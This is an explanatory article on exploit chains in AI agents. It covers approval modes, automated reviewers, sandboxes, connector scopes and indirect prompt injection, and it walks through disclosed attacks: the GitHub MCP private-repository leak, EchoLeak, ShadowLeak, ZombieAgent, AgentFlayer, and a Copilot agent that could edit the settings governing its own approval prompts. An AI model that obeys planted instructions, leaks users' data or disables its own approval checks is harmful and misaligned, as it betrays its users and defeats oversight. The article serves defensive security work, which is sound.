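# Exploit chains in AI agents with automatic approval, broad tool access and connectors that change outside systems

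## Agents, connectors, permissions and approval modes

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a task by calling tools in a loop. The tools are ordinary software functions, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message, and the agent uses them with its user's access to files and online services. Much of what the agent reads comes from people the user has never met, and many agents now act without anyone approving each step. These conditions allow exploit chains, which are sequences of steps, some harmless on their own, that together produce a harmful result for an attacker's benefit. An attacker can sometimes start a chain without access to the user's computer, by leaving a few sentences where the agent will read them.

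How far an exploit chain gets depends on which program carries out the agent's actions, whose credentials that program holds, and who or what checks an action before it runs.

### One request through the loop

Suppose the maintainer of a software project keeps a public repository, where anyone can report a bug by opening an issue, and a private one with unreleased code. She asks an agent to triage a new issue, which means working out which part of the code it concerns and replying to the person who reported it. The agent can read both repositories and post comments.

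The model only produces text. Software called the harness runs the model's tool calls and applies permissions and approvals. The harness sends the model the maintainer's request and a description of each available tool. The model then outputs a tool call, which consists of a tool's name and its arguments. Here the call is a request to read the issue, and the harness has not yet run it.

The harness then checks whether the call is permitted. Anthropic documents the order of this check for developers who build on the harness used by its coding agent, Claude Code. The harness applies deny rules before the permission mode, so they block a matching call in every mode. The mode may then approve the call. If it does not, the harness looks for an allow rule, a saved setting that lets every action matching a pattern run without a prompt. Any call still undecided goes to a function through which a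 person, or the developer's own program, decides.

If the call passes, the harness runs it and adds the result, the full text of the issue, to the model's context. The model then proposes another call, perhaps a search of the private repository for a function that the reporter named. The harness checks that call, runs it and returns the result, and the model then proposes a comment. The harness decides on each of these three calls separately, although the maintainer typed only one sentence.

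OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* describes tasks that start without anyone typing a prompt, when a new Gmail or Slack message arrives or when there is activity on a GitHub pull request (a proposed code change). A stranger who can send the right kind of message may therefore be able to start a run.

### Connectors and scopes

A connector is a link that lets an agent read or change an outside service such as email, a code host or a database. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Under MCP, a small server program publishes a list of tools, and the harness passes that list to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's development kits.

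The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on its own reading of the situation. It also states that a human able to deny tool calls "SHOULD" always be in the loop. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a strong recommendation rather than a requirement, and the protocol mandates no particular way for users to interact with tools. Whoever builds the harness decides whether a person sees a call before it runs.

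A connector usually gets access to an outside service through an OAuth grant. The user signs in to the service, sees the permissions that the connector requests, and approves them. The service then issues a token that carries those permissions. An API key is a simpler alternative, a secret string tied to an account, with whatever rights the account's owner gave it. Either credential has a scope, which is the set of data and operations it allows. In *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT*, OpenAI advises users to review the requested permissions before approving the connection.

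The token's scope does not change when the agent's task does. The maintainer may have connected both repositories months ago for another job, and the same token still opens both when the agent handles a stranger's bug report, even though the report may concern only the public one. Making the agent ask for approval more often does not narrow this access. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, changing an approval setting does not revoke access that the user has already granted at the service. The setting determines when the agent must stop, while the service still accepts whatever the grant allows. For apps that support it, OpenAI also lets an organisation's administrators choose which individual actions are available in ChatGPT, so a wider grant from the provider does not automatically add new ones.

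### Side effects

A side effect is a change or transmission outside the agent's conversation, such as a sent message, a deleted row or a network request. Posting the comment is a side effect, while reading the issue changes nothing outside the conversation. Some actions are harder to classify. Fetching a web page seems like reading, but it sends a request off the machine, and the URL can carry data.

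An MCP server can label a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat, or able to reach outside entities (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A tool without labels is assumed to be able to make destructive changes, unsafe to repeat, and able to reach outside entities. But the labels are only hints, and a dishonest server can mark a tool read-only even if it deletes files. Harnesses still rely on them. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, its coding agent, Codex, always requires approval for a connector call when the tool is labeled destructive. This rule is sensible for honest servers but gives little protection against servers that mislabel their tools.

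Calling a side effect "destructive" does not show whether it can be undone. Contributors to the Model Context Protocol (2026) have proposed a separate label for reversibility, since moving a file to the trash is destructive but easy to reverse. They have also proposed a label for tools that can send data out of the system. A 0–10 severity scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) centres on reversibility. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

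A tool correctly labelled non-destructive can have a trivial effect or a permanent one, depending on the text the agent puts into it. The comment tool in the triage example would get that label because a comment adds text and destroys nothing. The maintainer can delete a bad comment in seconds, but if it contained private code, deleting it does not undo the disclosure to anyone who has already read it.

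### Indirect prompt injection

Suppose the person who opened the issue is an attacker, and the bug report includes a passage addressed to any AI system that reads it, asking for material from the maintainer's other repositories in the reply. This is indirect prompt injection: instructions planted in content the agent reads, which it then treats as part of its task. The attacker has no access to the private repository and needs none, because the agent has it. (Agents can also do damage with no attacker present. In OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, the company warns in the same passage about prompt injection and about plain model errors during write actions, which can lose data.)

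Older software can reliably block attacks of this kind. A database can receive a query and a visitor's input through separate channels, and it will then never execute the input as a command, whatever the input contains. A language model has only one channel, so the harness joins its own instructions, the maintainer's request and the text of the issue into one sequence of tokens (the word fragments that models work on), and the model computes its next output from all of them. Markers in the sequence label who supplied each part, and developers train models to give the user's words priority over a tool result. This training produces a strong tendency to follow that priority, but the software does not enforce it.

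An agent cannot triage a bug report without acting on its contents to some degree, because a legitimate reporter will ask the reader to try certain steps or look at a certain file. Telling such a request from an attack requires judging whose interests it serves, which its syntax does not show. The Model Context Protocol maintainers therefore treat it as settled that models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from ones an attacker embedded in a web page, email or calendar event. Models do resist many attacks, and in tests that Anthropic commissioned, its latest models resisted nearly all of them. In the same tests, a competitor's model was much more susceptible, so the protection depends on which model is running.

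### Approval modes

If the model may follow an attacker's instructions, security depends heavily on what checks its tool calls before they run. Products use different names for their approval modes, but the modes follow much the same order, from a person reviewing every action to no one reviewing any.

The more cautious approval modes ask a person before each action, but they often exempt reads. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code's Manual mode reads without asking but asks before most file edits, shell commands and network access. ChatGPT's "Always ask" setting also asks before reading through a connector, while "Allow read actions" asks only before changes. With "Allow read actions", the maintainer would see one prompt, for the comment, after the agent had read the issue and the private code. Codex once had a policy of asking before any command outside a trusted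 set, but Vaughan (2026) reports in *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* that OpenAI has retired it.

Allow rules reduce the number of prompts and are the simplest form of automatic approval, which means running an action without a person deciding on that action. The user approves a pattern once, and the harness applies that decision to every later match. A rule for the project's test command is narrow, but a rule for any Python program allows almost everything, since a Python program can do nearly whatever its user can. Claude Code sets aside rules that broad when an automated reviewer is handling approvals. OpenAI warns in *Auto-review* that broad rules often erase the boundary its reviewer is meant to guard. A rule can also be too broad because it doesn't restrict a tool's arguments. For example, a rule that names only the comment tool approves every comment, whatever the comment contains.

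An automated reviewer is a separate model that approves or blocks the agent's proposed actions. Claude Code uses one in auto mode. Explicit rules apply first. Reads and most edits inside the working directory then pass without review, and nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Two of the default rules Anthropic lists apply to the triage example. The classifier should block the agent from sending private repository content to any public place, and from posting a comment that is really a command to another automated system.

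Claude Code and Codex give their reviewers different information. Claude Code removes tool results from the requests it sends to its classifier, so hostile text in a file or web page cannot influence the classifier directly. This also leaves the classifier with less evidence. It may have to recognise leaked code from the comment alone, without access to the private file. Codex's reviewer receives a compact transcript that includes relevant tool outputs, and it can make its own read-only checks. This gives it more evidence but also exposes it to more of what an attacker wrote.

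Both products limit how many blocked actions an agent can attempt. Claude Code goes back to prompting the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Codex aborts the current turn after three consecutive denials or ten within the last fifty reviews. If the reviewer returns no verdict, neither product runs the action. Claude Code's classifier also applies limits that the user states in conversation, such as an instruction not to publish anything yet, but the message may be lost if the harness later condenses the conversation. Deny rules still apply after that happens. Reviewers also make mistakes. In Anthropic's own trial, the classifier let through about one dangerous command in nine.

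OpenClaw, an open-source agent, combines these methods in a single mode. Commands on an allow-list run immediately, and the rest go to an automated reviewer, which sends a person any it cannot safely approve.

The last mode is full bypass, in which tool calls run immediately. Claude Code's version still applies deny rules, and it still prompts for or refuses a few actions, such as commands that would delete critical directories. Anthropic recommends bypass mode only inside isolated containers and virtual machines, but by its own count, a quarter of interactive sessions started in this mode as of June 2026.

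### What a sandbox limits

A sandbox is a set of limits that the operating system or network enforces on what a process can read, write or contact. Approval determines which actions an agent may attempt, while the sandbox limits what those actions can do. If a person or a reviewer wrongly approves a command that uploads a file, the upload will still fail in a sandbox without network access, unless the approval also lifted that limit.

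Codex combines a sandbox with approvals. By default, its commands can write only within the current workspace and cannot reach the network. Commands run without prompts or review inside those limits, and the agent must request approval to go beyond them. Replacing the human reviewer with a model doesn't change the limits, so OpenAI describes Auto-review as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Either control can also be used alone. Codex can work without prompts in a read-only sandbox, and Claude Code can prompt for each action without a sandbox. Codex's "Full access" removes both controls, while Claude Code's bypass mode removes approvals and leaves isolation to the user. OpenAI requires the sandbox for its own staff, allows network traffic to expected destinations, requires approval for unfamiliar ones, and turns on the automated reviewer.

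A sandbox of this kind does little in the triage example because it restricts the commands the agent runs on the machine. A connector call reaches the outside service by another route, using the connector's own credential, so the agent can still post its comment when command-line network access is off. The remaining controls on that step are the credential's scope and the approval of the call.

### Current defaults

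Most people keep the default settings, so the default mode matters more than the range of modes available. Until 2026 Claude Code asked before every file write and shell command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the automated reviewer on 24 March as an optional preview, for users who wanted fewer prompts without bypassing approval entirely. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and later versions extended it to interactive terminal and code-editor sessions on every plan. On 22 October Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would adopt the same default the next week on Pro, Max and Team, and that Enterprise administrators would be notified before any change to their default.

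OpenAI has kept a person as the default reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. Before Auto-review arrived in April 2026, Codex users chose between frequent prompts and full access (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). In the ChatGPT desktop app, automatic review and full access do not appear in the menu until the user enables them in the settings (OpenAI, *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide).

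| Product | Starting mode | Who decides when an action needs approval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, interactive sessions | Auto mode | Automated reviewer | Anthropic |
| Claude Code, scripted runs | Manual | Rules or the developer's own program; otherwise the harness denies the call | Anthropic |
| Most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team | Auto mode, from the week after 22 October 2026 | Automated reviewer | Anthropic |
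| Codex and local work in the ChatGPT desktop app | Ask for approval, inside a sandbox | The user | OpenAI |
| Connectors in ChatGPT | Allow low-risk actions, unless another setting overrides it | ChatGPT for low-risk actions; the user may have to confirm others | OpenAI |

Exceptions include organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law, which still start in Manual. ChatGPT's connector default is the hardest to determine, because OpenAI explains "low-risk" with examples rather than a rule. It lists sending a comment as an example of an action that may need additional review, so it is unclear whether the maintainer would see a prompt before the agent replied to the issue.

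## Why hostile input, broad access and automatic approval are worse together

The harm planted text can cause depends on what the agent reading it can do. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, note that the same string can be harmless in a sandboxed chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. In the triage example, a hostile bug report would achieve little if the agent could open only the public repository. If the agent read nothing from strangers, no outsider could steer it towards the private code. And if the maintainer checked every comment before it went out, she might recognise her unreleased code in one. The leak becomes possible when all three safeguards are missing.

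### Access that the task does not need

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight design principles for shared computers. One is least privilege, under which every program and every user "should operate using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, which makes improper use less likely and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects it.

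The triage agent breaks this principle whenever a bug concerns only public code, because its token grants the same access for every job. Allow rules have a similar weakness, because they apply an earlier approval to later actions. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted a system to check every access for authority, which they called complete mediation, and they were sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check. The maintainer may have approved comments when the agent could read only public code, and the rule still approves them after she connects the private repository.

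Least privilege doesn't make an agent safe, though. Suppose the maintainer's bug comes from a function in the private repository. The agent then needs to read private code to find the cause, and it needs the comment tool to reply. With only the access it needs, it can still leak the code. Saltzer and Schroeder described their principles, including least privilege, as warnings rather than absolute rules.

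OWASP, a community organisation that publishes rankings of software security risks, has adapted the idea to language models. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* defines excessive agency as the vulnerability that allows damaging actions in response to "unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated outputs" from a model, whatever made the model malfunction. The definition therefore covers plain mistakes as well as attacks. OWASP gives three root causes, and the triage agent could have all of them:

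- Excessive functionality means tools that the application does not need. The maintainer's connector may also offer to merge code or delete branches.
- Excessive permissions means rights at the outside service beyond what the application needs, such as a token for the private repository when the bug is in public code.
- Excessive autonomy means high-impact actions without independent verification and approval. If an allow rule covers the comment tool, comments go out this way.

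OWASP gives the example of a mail assistant that only needs to summarise messages but has a plugin that can also send them. A hostile email gets the assistant to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it to the attacker. The developer could prevent this with a plugin that only reads mail, a read-only OAuth grant, or a requirement that the user press "send" on every draft. The first two fixes are easy because the assistant doesn't need to send mail. The triage agent has to reply as part of its job, so only the third fix applies directly to its comment tool.

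OWASP also lists logging and caps on how many actions an agent can take in a given time as measures that limit damage without preventing it. A cap would help if an attacker wanted the agent to close thousands of issues, but it would not stop a leak that fits in one comment.

### Acting for two parties at once

An agent can also misuse access that its user had good reason to grant. Hardy described the general problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988) with a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's staff kept a compiler in a system directory and gave it permission to write files there so that it could record usage statistics. The compiler also let each user name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, it overwrote the billing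 records with the debugging output.

Hardy concluded that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its own permission and the user's, and could not keep them apart. Checking the file name would not have solved this, because users had good reasons to send output to other directories, the system directory held more than one sensitive file, and some people had a legitimate right to write there. Each new exception either created a security hole in a secure program or broke a working one. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

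His remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and authorises its use. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and each user would supply one for the debugging output. A user without access to the billing file could not supply a capability for it, so the compiler would not need to decide whether to allow the write.

The triage agent is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. A function name in a stranger's report is enough to make it search the private repository with the maintainer's token, and the code host returns the code because the token is valid. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns security teams that a valid credential may allow access to a system without establishing which actions are authorised, so teams must verify on whose behalf an agent is acting.

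It is harder to verify whose purpose an action serves when an agent takes it than when a compiler does. In Hardy's example, the user could influence only a file name, and the compiler's programmers knew which writes served the user and which served the company. A hostile bug report can influence the agent's whole goal, and no line of code records whether a given search originated with the maintainer or the reporter. The maintainer can still apply Hardy's remedy outside the model by giving each run only the access that suits the least trusted text it will read. For a stranger's bug report, that would be a token for only the public repository.

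In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk later formally defined freedom from confused deputy attacks and related it to information-flow integrity. In its simplest form, this integrity means that untrusted input has no influence on protected data or actions. A triage agent can hardly meet that standard in everything it does, because its job is to let a stranger's text influence where it looks.

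### Which combinations are dangerous

Least privilege and the confused deputy explain why access can be dangerous, but neither tells a user which tools to keep apart. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, offered a short test for this. Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against combining tools that together provide:

- access to the user's private data;
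- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any way for text or images under an attacker's control to reach the model;
- a means of external communication "that could be used to steal your data".

If an agent has all three, Willison argued, an attacker can easily trick it into sending private data out. The triage agent has all three because it can read the private repository, reads the stranger's issue and can post a public comment. A single connector may provide all three. Willison's example was GitHub's own MCP server, which could read public issues, read private repositories and open pull requests.

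He advises users to avoid the combination entirely, because he doesn't trust filters to make it safe. Vendors advertise products that catch 95% of attacks, and he calls that a failing grade in web security, where an attacker can keep searching for the other 5%. Vendors had promptly fixed almost all the cases he collected, usually by closing the outgoing channel, but they can't do the same for a user who combines tools from several suppliers.

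The word "easily" now looks too strong for some models. Willison wrote in June 2025 that a model had a "very good chance" of following instructions planted in a web page, but Anthropic's latest models resisted nearly all attacks in more recent tests that the company commissioned. The trifecta still describes when theft is possible, because better models make theft rarer but don't rule it out.

A more serious objection is that the trifecta covers only data theft. An attacker who wants the triage agent to delete a branch or close every open issue needs only hostile text and write access, not private data or an outgoing channel. In Hardy's example, too, the company lost its billing records without anyone having to read them. Saltzer and Schroeder had already listed unauthorised modification and denial of use separately from unauthorised release, and noted that a saboteur need not see the information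 he changes. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, acknowledged the gap and welcomed a rule from Meta that addresses it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) states that, until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, agents "must satisfy no more than two of the following three properties within a session":

- [A] the agent can process untrustworthy inputs;
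- [B] it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

Meta would not let an agent run autonomously if its task needs all three and it cannot start a new session with an empty context. In that case, Meta requires at least supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta modelled its rule on one from Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser. Chromium's version, which Willison (2025) quotes in *Chromium Docs*, allows code no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

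The triage agent has all three of Meta's properties, so the maintainer has to drop one. She could drop [A] by letting the agent read only issues from people she trusts, but then it would ignore the strangers whose reports she wanted help with. She could drop [B] by giving the agent a token for only the public repository, but its answers would be worse when the cause is in private code. She could drop [C] by having the agent draft a reply, which she would read and post herself. Meta also allows some configuration changes within a session, so the agent could read the issue, permanently lose its comment tool, and only then open the private code and write notes for the maintainer. That would prevent the leak, but the hostile text would still be in the agent's context and could distort the notes.

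Willison soon found a problem with Meta's rule as well. Its diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe", but he argued that untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state can together do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, not only private ones. An agent without [B] can write only to systems that do not matter for its user's security, such as a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

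The reply makes the rule consistent, but someone now has to decide which systems count as sensitive. For example, the triage agent might have a token for the public repository only. If the token only lets it post comments, the worst outcome is probably a false or embarrassing reply, and [B] is arguably absent. If the token also lets it change code that thousands of people install, the repository is a sensitive system even though it is public, and the agent has all three properties again.

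The Rule of Two also does not replace least privilege, as Meta acknowledges. A coding agent that reads only trusted text may satisfy the rule but have far more access to production systems than it needs, so a simple model error could do great damage. Conversely, the triage agent that needs private code satisfies least privilege but breaks the Rule of Two.

Meta's supervision clause leaves open whether an automated reviewer counts as a reliable means of validation. In October 2025 Meta preferred human approval and traditional software guardrails, and treated oversight by other agents as future research. Anthropic's reviewer let through about one in nine dangerous commands in the company's own trial, which would fail Willison's standard. Whether people do better is an empirical question. Meta notes that a compliant design can still fail, for example when a user blindly confirms a warning.

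### How paths multiply

These rules treat each property as either present or absent. But an agent may have several sources of hostile text and several ways to send data out, and the number of possible routes for a theft is the number of sources multiplied by the number of ways out.

Suppose the maintainer's agent reads public issues and incoming email. It can open the private repository, her mailbox and a customer database, and it can post comments and send mail. With 2 sources of hostile text, 3 stores of private data and 2 outgoing channels, there are 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations of source, store and channel. She then connects a chat service in which outsiders can message her, colleagues hold private conversations and the agent can post. This adds one source, one store and one channel, so there are now 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 combinations.

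Only one of the 24 new combinations lies entirely within the chat service. The other 23 join the chat service to something the maintainer had already connected. For example, a hostile chat message could lead the agent to copy customer records into an email. An administrator who reviewed the chat connector by itself would have missed these 23. When users can add connectors one at a time, each connector may pass a sensible review even though most of the new risk comes from combining it with the others.

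A destructive chain has fewer parts than a theft chain because it doesn't require an outgoing channel. If the agent can alter all three stores, two sources of hostile text give 2 × 3 = 6 ways to cause damage. Adding the chat service as both a source and a store raises this to 3 × 4 = 12. Removing every outgoing channel would eliminate the routes for theft but leave these 12 in place.

Tripling the count from 12 routes to 36 does not necessarily triple the risk, because limits on a tool's arguments may make some routes impossible and an attacker needs only one that works. The count also leaves out longer chains. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a review of attacks on agents, maps attacks as graphs that lead from attacker-controlled content to the final harm. It distinguishes "outcomes", which are harms such as theft or fraud, from "enablers", which give the attacker more to work with later, such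 as a foothold in the agent's long-term memory. If one run can save text that a later run trusts, the agent's own notes become another source of hostile input.

### Better approval or narrower scope

A user can respond to these risks by checking actions more carefully or by reducing what the agent can reach. A small calculation with invented figures helps to compare the two.

A hypothetical organisation runs its agent 10,000 times a year. The agent meets hostile text in 100 of those runs and obeys it in 5, so it attempts 5 harmful actions a year. Each action must first pass a gate, which may be a person, an automated reviewer or a set of rules. A weak gate misses 90% of harmful actions and lets through an average of 4.5 a year, while a strong gate misses 10% and lets through 0.5. Each harmful action that gets through costs $1,000 if the agent has narrow scope and $1,000,000 if it has broad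 scope.

| Gate | Harmful actions a year | Expected yearly loss, narrow scope | Expected yearly loss, broad scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (misses 90%) | 4.5 | $4,500 | $4,500,000 |
| Strong (misses 10%) | 0.5 | $500 | $500,000 |

At an average of 0.5 harmful actions a year, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 39% if runs are independent, since the chance of none is (1 − 0.00005)^10,000, or about 61%. With broad scope, one harmful action costs $1,000,000.

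The weak gate with narrow scope has an expected loss of $4,500 a year, compared with $500,000 for the strong gate with broad scope. The strong gate would have to miss only 0.09% of harmful actions to reduce its expected loss to $4,500.

This result depends on the invented losses. The strong gate is nine times better than the weak one, so narrow scope is the better control only if it reduces the loss per harmful action by more than a factor of nine. A token without access to production databases could plausibly do that, but one that only excludes a few unimportant files would not. The table also leaves out the value of broad access. If broad access let the agent save the organisation $1,000,000 of work a year, an accountant might accept an expected loss of $500,000, although a small company might not survive the year in which the loss occurs. The organisation can also use both controls, which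 brings the expected loss down to $500.

### When failures are not independent

Attackers respond to defences, but the calculation assumes that hostile text arrives at a fixed rate regardless of them. With the strong gate, a single attempt has a 0.5% chance of success (0.05 × 0.10). If attempts are independent, an attacker who can open bug reports for free has an even chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts. The limits that Claude Code and Codex place on blocked actions apply within a session or a turn, so they do less against attempts spread over many runs.

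Attackers can also learn from their failures. Willison reports that 14 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt to them. The attackers got past all 12, with success rates above 90% for most, although rates had been near zero in the original tests of most of the defences. A miss rate measured on a fixed list of attacks may therefore be a poor guide to how often a determined attacker will succeed. Gates may fail less often in use than in this experiment, since real attackers may have fewer attempts and less feedback than the researchers had.

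Controls can also fail together. Multiplying 5% by 10% assumes that the gate catches attacks that worked on the agent as often as it catches others. If the gate is a similar model reading the same text, an attack that works on the agent may also work on the gate. If the gate misses half of these attacks instead of a tenth, the organisation suffers 2.5 harmful actions a year rather than 0.5, with no change in the gate's published score.

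Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of separation of privilege helps explain this. They preferred a lock that needs two keys, because different people or programs can hold the keys, so no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. An agent and its reviewer provide this protection only if text that misleads one does not also mislead the other. This is a reason to keep tool results away from the reviewer, as Claude Code does. A narrow token helps in a different way, because the code host will deny access to the private repository even if the text has misled both models.

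Runs may be linked too. The 100 hostile encounters could all come from one text, perhaps in a popular document that many runs read. In the extreme case, the text either works on the agent and the gate every time or never works. The average is still 0.5 harmful actions a year, but there is now a 0.5% chance of 100 harmful actions and a 99.5% chance of none. With broad scope, the organisation then faces a small risk of losing $100 million instead of a substantial risk of losing $1,000,000. Looking only at the expected loss would miss this difference, because it is the same in both cases.

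### Harm from individually harmless actions

So far the gate has had a definite harmful action to catch, but in the triage example it is hard to say which action is harmful. The agent reads an issue, searches the private repository and posts a comment, and the maintainer would sometimes want it to do each of these things.

Allow rules often keep no record of earlier calls, so they check only the type of action and its destination. The maintainer wants the agent to read private code when it helps her privately, and to comment in public when it has worked only with public code. A rule that permits both actions also permits a run that reads private code and then comments in public. Such a rule cannot allow the two useful runs and stop the harmful one, because the difference depends on what the agent read before it commented.

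A reviewer that reads the comment has more information and may well recognise a block of copied source code. It will have more trouble with a plain-language description of an unreleased feature, which could look like a helpful reply. Whether that description is a leak depends on where the information came from, which the text may not show.

Saltzer and Schroeder described an early system, ADEPT, that tracked the classification levels of all the data that went into a file and automatically gave the output the highest of those levels. Under a similar rule, everything the triage agent wrote after opening the private repository would count as private, and the code host would refuse to publish it. This would stop the leak without anyone having to interpret the comment, but it would also stop the agent from posting "Thanks, we can reproduce this" after looking at a private file. Saltzer and Schroeder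 called such systems rare and their mechanisms incomplete, and modern versions for agents face the same tradeoff between safety and usefulness.

Repetition can also make harmless actions harmful. An agent that closes 4,000 issues in an hour could wreck a project's records, even though each closure would look like routine cleanup of a stale issue to a reviewer who saw it alone. Simply counting the closures would help more than examining any one of them closely.

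In other chains, the early steps set up later ones but do no immediate damage. A reviewer looking for theft or deletion has little reason to object when the agent saves a note or edits a configuration file. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang observe that many real attacks combine steps in this way, and that defences aimed at single points rarely work together. In their example, a document in a store that the agent searches contains disguised instructions, which lead the agent to expose its own prompt and then invoke a tool with too many privileges. A filter on documents, a check on outputs and a permission rule may each cover part of this chain while nobody is responsible for all of it.

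### Missing frequencies

The structural argument explains how risks combine, but the numbers in the example can't be derived from it. Someone would have to measure how often working agents encounter hostile text, how often they obey it, how often a gate fails to stop the resulting action, and how much harm each failure does.

Lists of risks do not provide these rates. OWASP (2026) says its latest ranking for language-model applications draws on thousands of real-world security incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that practitioners' concern moved excessive agency from sixth place to third in that edition, while prompt injection stayed first although recorded incidents were limited. A small number of incidents could mean that attackers seldom try, that defences work, or that victims do not notice. Calculating a rate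 also requires a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong, which a collection of incidents omits.

Dehghantanha proposes measures that an operator could compute from records of an agent's actions, including an "Unsafe Action Rate" and a "Time-to-Contain". Such figures from real deployments would replace some of the guesses above and could greatly change the expected losses. If hostile text reached one run in 10,000 instead of one in 100, the expected annual loss would be $5,000 with the strong gate and broad scope, and $45 with the weak gate and narrow scope. The ratio would stay the same because both losses are proportional to that rate, but an organisation might reasonably decide that neither loss was worth much effort to prevent.

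## Exploit chains demonstrated in shipped products

Security researchers have not measured these rates, but they have carried out complete exploit chains against products in use at the time. A demonstration confirms that each step works on real software, which is only an assumption in the structural argument. In most of the cases below, the researchers told the vendor first and published after a fix was released.

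Some exploit chains never triggered an approval prompt, and others turned the prompts off. In software build pipelines, approvals that were each reasonable on their own together allowed a leak.

### Leaks that met no approval prompt

The triage example closely resembles an attack on GitHub's MCP server that the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated in May 2025. The attacker opened an issue containing malicious instructions in a public repository, and the repository's owner asked an agent running in Claude Desktop to look at the open issues. The agent followed the instructions, read the owner's private repositories with the same token it used for the public one, and opened a public pull request containing what it found, including personal details such as the owner's salary. Claude Desktop could ask for approval before each tool call, but Invariant Labs noted that many users choose to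 allow a tool permanently, which lets the chain run without interruption.

As in the triage example, a token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak, and a person reviewing the pull request before it was submitted could have stopped it. Invariant Labs traced the problem to the way agents combine tools rather than to a bug in the server's code, so GitHub could not fix it with an ordinary server patch.

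Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions from an employee's mail and company files, had a similar weakness, but the attack involved no tool call that a user might have approved. Aim Labs, a security research team, disclosed the chain in June 2025 as EchoLeak. The attacker only had to send the employee an email. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal material and followed the instructions in it. Its answer included an outside web address with some of the internal material attached, and the employee's browser automatically sent that material to the address when it displayed the answer. Microsoft's filters against planted instructions did not stop the attack.

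Copilot had only read documents and written a reply, neither of which required the employee's consent. Displaying the reply leaked the data. A display that refused to load anything from unapproved addresses would have prevented the leak, even with Copilot fully under the attacker's influence. Microsoft fixed the flaw, registered as CVE-2025-32711, on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It reported no affected customers.

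Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data* describes two such chains that researchers at Radware, another security company, found in ChatGPT. In one, ShadowLeak, a single email caused ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, which carries out long research tasks by itself, to send data from the user's Gmail inbox to the attacker. The data left from OpenAI's cloud rather than the user's computer, so security software on the computer or the employer's network could not detect the transfer.

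OpenAI responded by restricting how ChatGPT opens web addresses. Zvika Babo of Radware then found a way around the restriction. He called the attack ZombieAgent and reported it in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December. The attack again began with an email, and the user only had to ask ChatGPT for an ordinary task involving Gmail. It could also expose data from Outlook, Google Drive and GitHub if the user had connected them. Babo showed that an attacker could keep receiving the user's conversations after the first theft, and that the attack could spread to new targets.

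ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent show the weakness of closing one outgoing channel at a time. OpenAI's first fix left the hostile email in the inbox and the connectors in place, so Babo only needed another channel for sending data out. An agent that could access only the messages relevant to its task would have had less to leak through either channel.

In 2025 Zenity, an AI agent security company, demonstrated a chain called AgentFlayer against ChatGPT's connectors. According to Hackread's *AgentFlayer 0-click exploit abuses ChatGPT Connectors to Steal 3rd-party app data*, the stolen data left when ChatGPT displayed an image, and OpenAI's safeguards did not prevent it. A rule that requires approval only before changes to an outside service would not cover this leak.

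### Agents that could turn off their own approvals

An approval prompt gives little protection if the agent can change the setting that produces it. In mid-2025, GitHub Copilot's agent mode, a coding agent in Microsoft's editor VS Code, could do this. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, explains the flaw (CVE-2025-53773).

Copilot could create and change files in the project folder without asking, and the editor wrote each change to disk immediately instead of holding it for review. Copilot normally asked before running terminal commands, but this file access also let it edit a settings file that controlled those confirmations.

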